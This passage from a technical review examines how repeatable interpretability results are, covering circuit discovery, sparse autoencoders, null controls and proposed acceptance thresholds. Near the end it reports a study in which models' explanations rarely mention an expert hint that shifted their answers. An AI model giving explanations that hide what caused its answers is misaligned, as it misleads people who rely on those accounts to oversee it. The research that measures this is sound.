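Mahale ran the largest test of settings, which covered 15,840 combinations for GPT-2 small on the "Anna and Tom" task, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. From each circuit, Mahale derived a statement of which layers were most involved and how widely the behaviour was spread across components.

Half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the plan's criterion, which left 7,561. Mahale discarded 0.3% of the combinations that used *comprehensiveness*, a metric of the damage from removing a circuit, and 78% of those that used *sufficiency*, a metric of how well the circuit works alone. The surviving circuits are therefore not a balanced sample of the original plan, and 52% of them come from the comprehensiveness metric.

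The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but this mostly reflects differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if every smaller circuit lay wholly inside every larger one, Mahale's counts of circuits by size would give a median of about 5%. The mean is more informative. It was 14%, whereas perfectly nested circuits would have a mean of about 29%, so the circuits also differ in which connections they include.

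The derived statements differed in 73% of pairs, and the most common one covered only 41% of the combinations, well short of what Mahale's proposed rule for regulatory filings would require. Circuit size matters here too, since each statement includes a size category:

| Pairs compared | Statements that differ |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73% |
| Circuits found with the same metric | 59% |
| All circuits, size left out of the statement | 57% |
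| Circuits with the same number of connections | 27% |
| Random circuits with the same number of connections | 42% |

The 27% figure includes many circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all of which led to the same statement. Without them, circuits of equal size led to different statements in about 45% of pairs.

The comparison with random circuits shows that the discovered ones carry some information, as Mahale acknowledges. Their advantage over random circuits comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the model, so they always lead to the same statement. Discovered circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 connections, however, still disagreed in more than half of pairs.

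Settings that affect a circuit's size may have little effect on the statement. The kind of intervention and the kind of corruption, acting together, accounted for 79% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between statements far more than fixing any other setting. A regulator who standardised the settings that made circuits most alike in size would still get conflicting statements.

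### What the small effect of the seed means

Fixing the seed, and with it the sample of sentences, removed almost none of the disagreement in Mahale's study. Changing only the seed could still change a statement. Analyses with the same seed can differ in every other setting, so the comparison mainly detects seeds that shift all analyses towards the same statement. If every combination of seed and settings produced a statement at random, fixing the seed would remove none of the disagreement, even though changing only the seed would often change the statement.

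On the same model and task, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped by 0.67 to 0.89 when only the data changed, but by only 0.04 after some changes of method. Both studies suggest that the choice of method can affect the discovered circuit much more than the choice of sentences.

Mahale answers the argument that different circuits may do the same job by pointing to their near-zero kappa. This is a good reply for the collection as a whole, but a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. Because they can't do the task, they aren't evidence that there are two ways of doing it. Larger circuits are better evidence, because they reached 95% accuracy and still shared few of their errors. Nearly all the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Their study mostly changed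 only the data, so its result explains low overlap between samples better than low overlap between methods.

Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia 160M. The 73% figure could be quite different for other models or tasks, particularly if the analysts fix the size of the circuit in advance.

### Leaving out the borderline components

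If close decisions cause much of the disagreement, an analyst could refuse to make them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by running an ordinary discovery method many times on random parts of the dataset:

1. They delete each example with a fixed probability $p$ and find a circuit from the examples that remain.
2. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
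3. They include a component if the evidence shows that its inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$, usually 95%, and exclude it if the rate is below $1-\tau$.
4. They abstain on every other component, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

This comes with a guarantee about small changes to the dataset. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. A random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the discovery method then sees the same examples as before. A component's inclusion rate can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. If it starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

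$$r\le\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which allows one changed image out of 50. For GPT-2 small, they allowed up to 59 changed prompts out of 100. Reaching 59 required deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, leaving one on average.

Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority vote stays unchanged, although they write that the certified circuit does. With the image settings, changing one example could lower a component's inclusion rate from 95% to 55%. Most runs would still include the component, but a new certification would abstain on it, so the certified circuit would change.

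To test agreement, they used an image classifier and 100 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds for each kind of object, and the mean overlap was 0.97. But the seed only determined which images to delete in each run, while the 50 images and all the settings stayed the same. The underlying method involves no chance, so without the random deletions it would return the same circuit every time. The 0.97 is therefore not comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found after resampling the data.

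The high agreement is also largely due to the number of runs behind each circuit. With 1,000 runs, a component's inclusion rate has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points, so few components can cross the cut-off when the analysis is repeated. Abstaining moves the cut-off from 50% to about 95%, so the borderline components are now those with rates just above the new cut-off. A simple majority vote over 1,000 runs might be nearly as repeatable, but Anani and colleagues compared the two methods only on accuracy.

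In that comparison, abstaining did better than majority voting. The pictures also suggest that an analyst would want to leave out some borderline components. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces, while many of those left out responded to hands and wrists.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that much more accurate than the model isn't reproducing what the model does. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own kind of object, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

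In a more demanding test, Anani and colleagues found the circuits again from different collections of photographs. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although both varied a lot on one of the four collections. The comparison may somewhat favor certification, because it used the circuit size where certification had its largest advantage in accuracy.

To achieve this stability, the procedure abstains on some components. With 50 images per object and guarantees for larger changes, it abstained on 50–75% of components, but with 500 images the rate fell below 30%. A reader therefore needs the abstention rate as well as the overlap, because a procedure could produce perfectly consistent results by abstaining on everything.

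Certification can reduce the effect of the data sample, but the circuit still depends on which scoring method the analyst chooses. Anani and colleagues tried three methods on the image classifier, and at their most accurate sizes the certified circuits kept about 34%, 50% and 59% of the components. Even if the largest circuit contained all of the smallest, their overlap (intersection over union) would be only about 0.57.

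An analyst could select connections by how often they appear across different settings instead of across different subsets of the data. Méloux and colleagues did something similar when they varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the task about years. Of the 464 connections that appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits, only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them.

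## Why agreement between runs does not show that a result is correct

Suppose 20 analysts run the same circuit analysis. Twelve conclude that a behaviour is located in the model's early layers, and eight conclude that it is in the late layers. If only one answer is right, at least eight analysts are wrong, and perhaps all 20 are. The share of runs with the correct answer can't exceed the share with the most common answer, but it can be as low as zero. In Mahale's study of circuit settings, 41% of the combinations led to the most common statement, so at most 41% led to the correct one. Complete agreement would have raised that limit to 100% without showing that the answer was right.

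For a numerical result, such as an LLC estimate, the relation is exact. Write the result of run $j$ as

$$x_j=\theta+b+e_j$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $b$ is a bias common to all runs, and $e_j$ is an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ runs has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The bias $b$ is the same in every run, so it cancels from the difference between two runs, $e_j-e_k$, and no number of reruns can estimate it. If $\sigma=5$ and $b=10$, averaging 100 runs reduces the typical error only from 11.2 to 10.0. High agreement between runs therefore shows only that $\sigma$ is small, though a lack of agreement does limit how precise a claim can be.

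### How unreliable measurements weaken a correlation

Researchers often check a measurement by correlating it with something else, for example to see whether features with better labels matter more to the model. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation. Let $r^*$ be the correlation between the noise-free values, and let $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ be the two reliabilities, measured as intraclass correlations. If the errors are independent, the correlation to expect is

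$$r_{\text{obs}}=r^*\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, gives an example in which one measure has a reliability of 0.80 and the other 0.90. Their correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.85, even if both measure exactly the same thing.

A measure's validity can be no higher than the square root of its reliability. This limit is slightly looser than psychologists' rule that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a test with a reliability of 0.40 can still correlate at 0.63 with a perfectly measured quantity. Van der Ben and colleagues tested automatic label scores on Pythia 160M and found an intraclass correlation of 0.18 when they drew new examples, which puts the limit for those scores at 0.42.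 A weak correlation with such a score is therefore poor evidence that two things are unrelated.

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$ should recover $r^*$. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, did this for two scores of how hard each training image is for a classifier, and the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.88. But when they applied the standard correction separately to 100 classes of about 500 images each, 70 of the classes got impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can inflate the result enormously. The correction is therefore least dependable for the noisiest measurements, even though they need the largest correction.

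It also assumes that the two measurements have independent errors. When Li and Ni computed both scores from the same training run, the errors had a correlation of 0.28. An error correlation of $c$ adds

$$c\sqrt{(1-\rho_X)(1-\rho_Y)}$$

to the observed correlation. If both reliabilities are 0.5 and the two quantities are unrelated, a $c$ of 0.28 produces a correlation of 0.14, which the correction then doubles. The same false correlation would appear again with every new seed. Computing the two scores from different runs removes it.

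### Errors that every run shares

A flawed setting affects every run that uses it, as when SGLD chains all leave the region they were meant to explore. The training objective can also bias every run in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, because these contribute most to the reconstruction. Further runs would probably miss the same rare features, and an analyst could mistake that agreement for evidence that the features don't exist.

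Reconstruction is also among the most repeatable measures of an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested four SAE variants, and all four core reconstruction scores put the variants in the same order with each of three seeds. A researcher who chose a benchmark for its repeatability would therefore choose reconstruction, which can score well even when the SAE misses most of the true features.

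An uninformative result can be perfectly repeatable. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where a common way to simplify a complicated system is to find a few variables whose future values can be predicted from their current ones. A "simplification" that turns every state into zero meets this requirement, because the next value is always zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and numerical errors caused the five failures. Every rerun would agree exactly, so the researchers could reject it only by also requiring the simplified description to preserve quantities they had chosen beforehand.

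### Plausible features in random networks

Some methods find interpretable structure in almost any network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then had a language model write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

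The labels did describe when the features were active, so the scores weren't meaningless. A random network still responds to each word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving a word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

They also found that the variety of words that activate a feature did distinguish the networks, since it increased in the later layers of trained models but not in random ones. They claim only that a high average label score doesn't prove that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one. Agreement between seeds can be more informative here, as Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a randomised GPT-2 showed.

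Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained model and randomising parts of the SAE. Their baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's activations (0.73 against 0.72). The last result matters because researchers often treat a successful intervention as the strongest evidence for a feature.

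However, the strongest baseline was only partly random. Its feature directions could move until their cosine with the random starting direction fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. With completely fixed directions, probing scores stayed close to normal, but the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the explained variance of one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning therefore does affect the standard scores, though less than many users would assume. Reruns would reveal the completely fixed version, because two dictionaries fixed at different random directions would agree only at chance level.

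### Labels that claim too much

In a randomised Pythia 6.9B, Heap and colleagues found a feature that was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The SAE may have worked perfectly and the activations may recur in every run, but the label is still wrong.

A label can also be accurate but claim more than the evidence supports. *Position* separates three kinds of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. An analyst needs evidence about a particular request to say that a particular change would have made the model refuse it. Repeating the probe, however often, strengthens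 only the claim about decoding.

### Testing against explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

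*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems and distinguishes four. The first is that an estimate can be noisy, and this is the problem that reruns mainly address. The other three are that all the available kinds of explanation can fit badly, that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and that the quantity measured can differ from the one in the claim.

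For false findings like the salmon's, the paper proposes testing against an explicit alternative. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If $m$ of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the p-value can be as low as 0.01. With only one, it can't fall below 0.5.

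The researchers tried this on BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. The test can also support a finding. In Pythia 160M, the word embeddings alone explained 45% of the variance in the location of places. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the model's own final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

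A test can fail because the sample is too small. The real BERT's advantage on sentiment grew in later layers, so a sample larger than 1,000 sentences might have made it significant. The layers that failed on parts of speech still contain information about them, because much of it comes from the words themselves. Their failure is evidence against the claim that those layers computed the information. The choice of which weights to randomise also affects what the test measures. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, whereas keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything.

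### Null, positive and consequence tests

Beating an empty alternative doesn't establish what a finding means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures this gap with three rates:

- The *null acceptance rate* is the share of deliberately empty candidates that a test accepts.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts. A test that rejected everything would have a perfect null rate, so this one is needed as well.
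- The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted candidates that also pass a separate test of what the claim implies.

The researchers applied the idea to SAEs on two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They assigned each feature the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the feature if that word was then more than four times as common as usual. They also made four null features per SAE, such as a random direction and a scrambled copy of a real feature. The test rejected all 16.

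They then took the 150 highest-scoring features from each SAE and, on new text, subtracted each one's contribution from the activations. If a feature helps the model predict its word, this should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but belonged to other words. Over-representation was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted features lacked support from the second test.

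The zero null rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the null features scored at most 1.2 on a test with a threshold of 4. The researchers themselves say that the suite "tests little". A null feature that scored just below the threshold would have been more informative.

The 45% is also uncertain. The researchers checked whether the subtraction test could detect real effects by applying it to directions chosen to influence the word in question. This check worked only for the two Pythia 160M layers, where the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the SAE's features. If the test were equally sensitive to those features, the true share would be about 0.40/0.90, or 44%. But the test may be less sensitive to ordinary features, whose effects are weaker than those of the chosen directions. A second intervention, which added a feature where it was normally inactive, supported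 65% of the 405, but it had no matched controls.

Counting the 191 features with too few test examples as failures would lower the 45% to 31%. That seems too harsh, because 118 of them shared a single word fragment, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from one article and never appeared in the test text. The researchers also revised their method after seeing a first result, but this hardly changed the main figure, which had been 46%. A larger gap is that they trained only one SAE per layer, so their results can't show whether features that recur across seeds are more likely to pass.

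### Results that vary and still support a claim

A conclusion about an average can be firm even when agreement on the individual items is poor. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) notes that this effect had replicated in every attempt in a large multi-laboratory project. Tasks like this can still rank people unreliably, because nearly everyone shows a similar effect.

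Suppose the true slowdown averages 80 milliseconds and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, while the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. The reliability, which is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between people, is 100/500, or 0.2. But with 50 people, the average is about 25 standard errors above zero. Similarly, an analyst can be sure that switching off the heads in a circuit harms a model on average without knowing which head matters most.

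*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that noise still makes differences between groups harder to detect. When a difference is measured in standard deviations, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.2, a true difference of 0.5 looks like 0.22, and detecting it takes about five times as many people, features or models as it would with a perfectly reliable measure.

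Variation between runs is sometimes informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component is enough on its own, so a search for the smallest circuit could return A or B. If the search broke ties at random, about half of all pairs of runs would return circuits with no overlap, and an analyst could correctly infer that there are two routes. If it always chose A, the runs would agree, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that B plays no part.

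An intervention would help here, but a random network wouldn't, because both circuits are real. If the analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B outputs 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large model, the analyst doesn't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Two SAEs that agree on a plane but divide it differently pose a similar problem.

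### Which check catches which error

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new seeds | A result that depends on one random start | Any error that all runs share |
| Null model | A result that appears without the learned mechanism | A wrong interpretation of a real difference |
| Positive control | A test too weak to detect a true effect | A test that also accepts false ones |
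| Intervention | A label or correlation with no matching effect on behaviour | Other mechanisms that would have the same effect |
| Second method | A flaw in one method | A flaw that both methods share |

Researchers also need to use these checks together. They need to compare an intervention score with a null model, as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs show, and with a positive control, as the failed checks on Pythia 410M show.

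A second method is most useful when it could fail for different reasons. Two circuit methods that use the same corrupted sentences will share any error those sentences cause. The two interventions in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* were more independent, since one removed a feature where it was active and the other added it where it was inactive. Of the 183 features that passed the first test, 162 also passed the second, which makes the findings for those 162 more credible. But 100 of the 222 features that failed the first test passed the second. For those 100, the first test may have been too weak, or the feature may be able to influence a word without normally doing so, and repeating either test would not show which explanation is correct.

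## Acceptance rules that have been proposed

Agreement between runs can't prove a result right, but researchers can refuse to interpret results that fall below a minimum level of agreement. Since 2025, several groups have proposed such minimums for interpretability. Most of these thresholds are conventions, and a few are much easier or harder to meet than they look.

### A minimum overlap for circuits

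Méloux and colleagues propose a rule for whole circuits. The analyst repeats circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the data and averages the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. If the mean is above 0.8, the analyst may report the circuit as stable. Otherwise, the analyst can still publish it but should add caveats about its structure. Méloux and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold "a tentative suggestion" and don't derive it.

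Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their connections, so an index of 0.8 means they share 89%. Differences in size also lower the index, so a circuit contained entirely in one that is 30% larger scores below 0.8.

Differences in circuit size can lower the index substantially in practice. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and compares the resulting circuits across three seeds. The median index was 0.83 for continuing a repeated sequence but only 0.53 for the "Anna and Tom" task. On the latter task, a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would have an index of 0.87, so the low index was mostly due to the difference in size.

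The number of resamples matters too. The built-in stability check in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, uses only three. In the bootstrap runs of Méloux and colleagues, the index varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.19. With that much variation, a mean from three resamples has a standard error of 0.11 to 0.15, so a circuit whose long-run mean is 0.7 could easily pass. With 100 resamples, the standard error is at most about 0.03.

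### Voting on single connections

Other rules decide whether to keep each connection separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent extractions and keeping the connections that appear in at least two. They chose this by analogy with the majority vote they had used across five conditions. A connection that appears in each run with probability $p$ passes a two-out-of-three vote with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. The vote removes most flukes, since a connection with a 5% chance of appearing in a run is kept less than 1% of the time, but it doesn't help with borderline connections, since one with a 50% chance is still kept half the time.

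*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the vote to settings instead of data. Of the connections found under 25 combinations of settings, only 625 (2.5%) appeared under all 25. Their average estimated influence was about 70 times that of connections that appeared only once. But the rank correlation between how often a connection appeared and the effect of removing it was just 0.29, so unanimity selected repeatable connections more reliably than important ones.

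Voting of this kind goes back to *stability selection*, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010 for problems such as finding the few genes that predict a disease. The analyst draws a random half of the data, runs a selection method on it, and repeats this many times. The analyst then keeps every variable that the method chose in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves. If the method chooses $q$ of $p$ variables on average, the expected number of irrelevant variables that the analyst keeps is at most

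$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

To prove the bound, suppose an irrelevant variable is no more likely to be chosen than one picked at random, so the method chooses it in any given half with probability at most $q/p$. Two halves that don't overlap are independent, so the method chooses it in both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. A variable chosen in a fraction $\pi$ of all halves must be chosen in both halves of at least a fraction $2\pi-1$ of the splits. An irrelevant variable meets this condition with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and summing over at most $p$ variables gives the bound.

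For circuits made up of 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the bound is 1.5 false connections at $\pi=0.9$ and 6.2 at $\pi=0.6$. The guarantee doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be chosen. A connection whose true score is just below the cut-off gets into the circuit far more often than one with no effect. The certification procedure of Anani and colleagues doesn't make that assumption, but it guarantees only that small changes to the dataset won't change the result of a majority vote.

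### A rule for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation before they put a system on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions about them.

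The documentation duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

The Act doesn't mention circuits or set a level of agreement. Mahale proposes a rule that a standards body could adopt for providers who want to use circuits as evidence:

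1. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. The provider publishes fixed code that turns a circuit into a statement about the system. A language model may not do this, because it would add its own variation.
3. The provider runs the combinations of settings and computes $\pi^*$, the share that lead to the most common statement.
4. The claim is *filable* at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$.
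5. The provider also reports how often two statements disagree and how many combinations produced no circuit.

Mahale set three tolerances before the study, requiring 95%, 90% and 80% agreement between repeated runs. They are judgements about what an assessment body might accept. The highest agreement was 73%, below all three tolerances, for the simplest statement addressed to an affected person, which had only two possible versions. If a claim fails a tolerance, the provider cannot file it at that tolerance but could still make a different claim.

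Mahale justifies the 80% rule on the grounds that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, but 80% is lenient by that standard. If 80% of combinations of settings lead to the same statement, two analysts who choose their settings at random will agree 64% to 68% of the time. For them to agree 90% of the time, the share has to be about 95%.

Combinations that produce no circuit don't count towards $\pi^*$. About half of Mahale's combinations produced none, and counting them would lower the share for the main statement from 41% to 20%.

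*Veridical Data Science* (2020), by Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier, sets out three principles for data analysis: predictability (a result should predict new data well), computability (the computation should be feasible) and stability (the result should survive reasonable changes to the data, the method and the analyst's judgement calls). It gives no universal pass mark. Analysts have to justify in writing which changes they consider reasonable, and they discard models that predict poorly before they test the stability of the rest. This screening would remove Mahale's 2,492 circuits of ten connections, because they were right only about half the time. None of them can have led to the most common statement, which describes circuits spread over many components, so removing them would raise that statement's share to about 61%, still too low for any of the three tolerances.

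### Recurring features and the 0.7 cut-off

Gerasimov and colleagues call an SAE feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of reruns with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The 95% threshold is a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that the set of stable features depends on both thresholds. The rule classifies individual features and does not set a threshold for accepting a whole dictionary.

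In their comparison of designs on GPT-2, standard SAEs had the largest share of stable features, up to 81%. The SAE that reached 81% explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, whereas the main TopK SAE explained 89% and had 52% stable features. The differences were smaller between SAEs that reconstructed the activations equally well. At 90% of variance explained, 50% of features were stable for TopK and 60% for JumpReLU, a design that learns an activation threshold for each feature. Requiring a high share of stable features would therefore push researchers towards SAEs that reconstruct less well.

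A looser requirement can still be useful. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structures. Among 4,881 features of moderate frequency, selecting those with a cross-seed stability of at least 0.5 nearly doubled the share that matched known biological concepts. But stability predicted interpretability no better than a simpler measure that needs only one sparse autoencoder.

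The cosine cut-off of 0.7 comes from two separate measurements of particular SAEs. One is EleutherAI's comparison of encoder and decoder matches, and the other is Leask and colleagues' test of which GPT-2 features add new information.

There is also a geometric argument for a number close to 0.7, although neither group used it. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with each. Above that value, no direction can match both. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, prove the general version. If the two closest features are at an angle $\theta$, a match is guaranteed to be unique above

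$$\cos(\theta/2)$$

For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.2, so the cut-off must be at least 0.77 to rule out double matches. A cut-off of 0.7 is slightly too low.

Tajfar and Tajfar also tested a stricter threshold from earlier work, $\cos(\theta/3)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between features. A learned direction that meets this threshold for one feature is at least twice as far, in angle, from every other feature. The threshold is 0.87 for perpendicular features and higher for closer ones. In small dictionaries whose true features were known, 55% of the features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered" across three seeds, although the average best-match cosine changed by at most 0.0054. The verdicts were not repeatable even with a threshold derived from geometry, because many features had scores close to it.

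### Cut-offs from medicine and content analysis

For automatic label scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check*. The analyst repeats the scoring with one part changed, by default the random draw of example texts. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the highest-scoring features is at least twice the chance level. If either test fails, researchers should use the scores to compare papers only with caution, or not at all.

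The 0.5 threshold comes from a 2016 guideline in a chiropractic journal, in which Terry Koo and Mae Li rate anything lower as poor reliability. No score met the threshold across random draws, where the highest value was 0.35. When only the wording of the labels changed, the highest value was 0.93.

For the overlap, van der Ben and colleagues cite Ludmila Kuncheva's 2007 work on feature selection. Requiring twice the overlap expected by chance is a very low bar here. Two random top tens from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so two rankings would pass if they shared an average of about 0.8.

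Content analysis has a longer history of such rules. Researchers have several people sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable news coverage, and check whether they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha_K=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Klaus Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. For Cohen's kappa, many researchers use the labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions arbitrary.

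Méloux and colleagues' rule and Krippendorff's both use 0.8, but for different measures. Krippendorff's alpha also requires several items to compare. Mahale's statements all describe one behaviour of one model, so the observed and expected disagreement are calculated from the same statements and are equal. Alpha would therefore be zero even if 99% of the statements matched. A regulator would need statements about several behaviours to use alpha to correct filability for chance.

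### Tests fixed before the data

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets conditions for claiming that a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused the answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

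Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that predicts which option the sentence named. The test was to erase the activations' component along that direction, or swap it for the component from a prompt naming another option, and measure how the start of the explanation changed. On the scale used, 1 is the effect of really changing the sentence. Comparison directions showed what an irrelevant edit would do. One kind came from the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels. To pass, a result has to meet three conditions with the same seed:

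- The 95% interval for the fitted direction's effect excludes zero.
- The comparison direction produces less than half as large an effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio.
- The 95% interval for the comparison direction's own effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

Eftekharizadeh fixed these conditions before looking at the test data and did not allow one seed to make up for another. There is no rule for how many seeds must pass. The seeds change only the comparison directions, so three passes are weaker evidence than three independent analyses. If a result fails, the conclusion is "not established", and the researcher may not try another method on the same test data.

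An effect is hardly specific if an irrelevant direction produces half of it, which is a reason for the limit of one half, but 40% would have been just as defensible. The limit of 0.10 made no difference. The largest effect of a fitted direction was 0.0028, and every comparison met the third condition.

Of the four models, only Llama 3.2 1B passed, and only for swapping. It met the conditions with all three seeds, but the effect was 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of changing the sentence. The edits along the fitted direction were also roughly 3 to 12 times larger than those along the comparison directions, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and did not change the conditions afterwards.

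Results from the same model show why it helps to fix the conditions first. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on earlier data used to prepare the test, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) studies how trained models adapt to new tasks. It counts a property as stable if the property's coefficient of variation across seeds is below 0.25 in at least four of six models, and then in at least two thirds of a separate group of models. The researchers registered this rule before their main experiments. One ratio they measured varied more than a hundredfold between seeds of the same model. Reporting only the median would have hidden this variation.

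### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much one training example affected a model's behaviour on one test example. Researchers usually define this effect as the change in the test example's loss when they retrain the model without the training example. Retraining also changes the loss for other reasons, such as new starting weights.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise by repeatedly training small image classifiers with and without single examples. The standard deviation of the effect was often larger than its average size. They recommend using attribution only for pairs of examples where the standard deviation is much smaller than the average effect, but do not say how much smaller. They found such pairs in several experiments, but only rarely.

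They also tested whether each pair's effect differed from zero. For a set of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the training data changed, but 0.331 when the starting weights changed. For a set of small photographs, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692, respectively. If there were no effect, an accurate test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so the typical pair of photographs showed little sign of a reliable effect.

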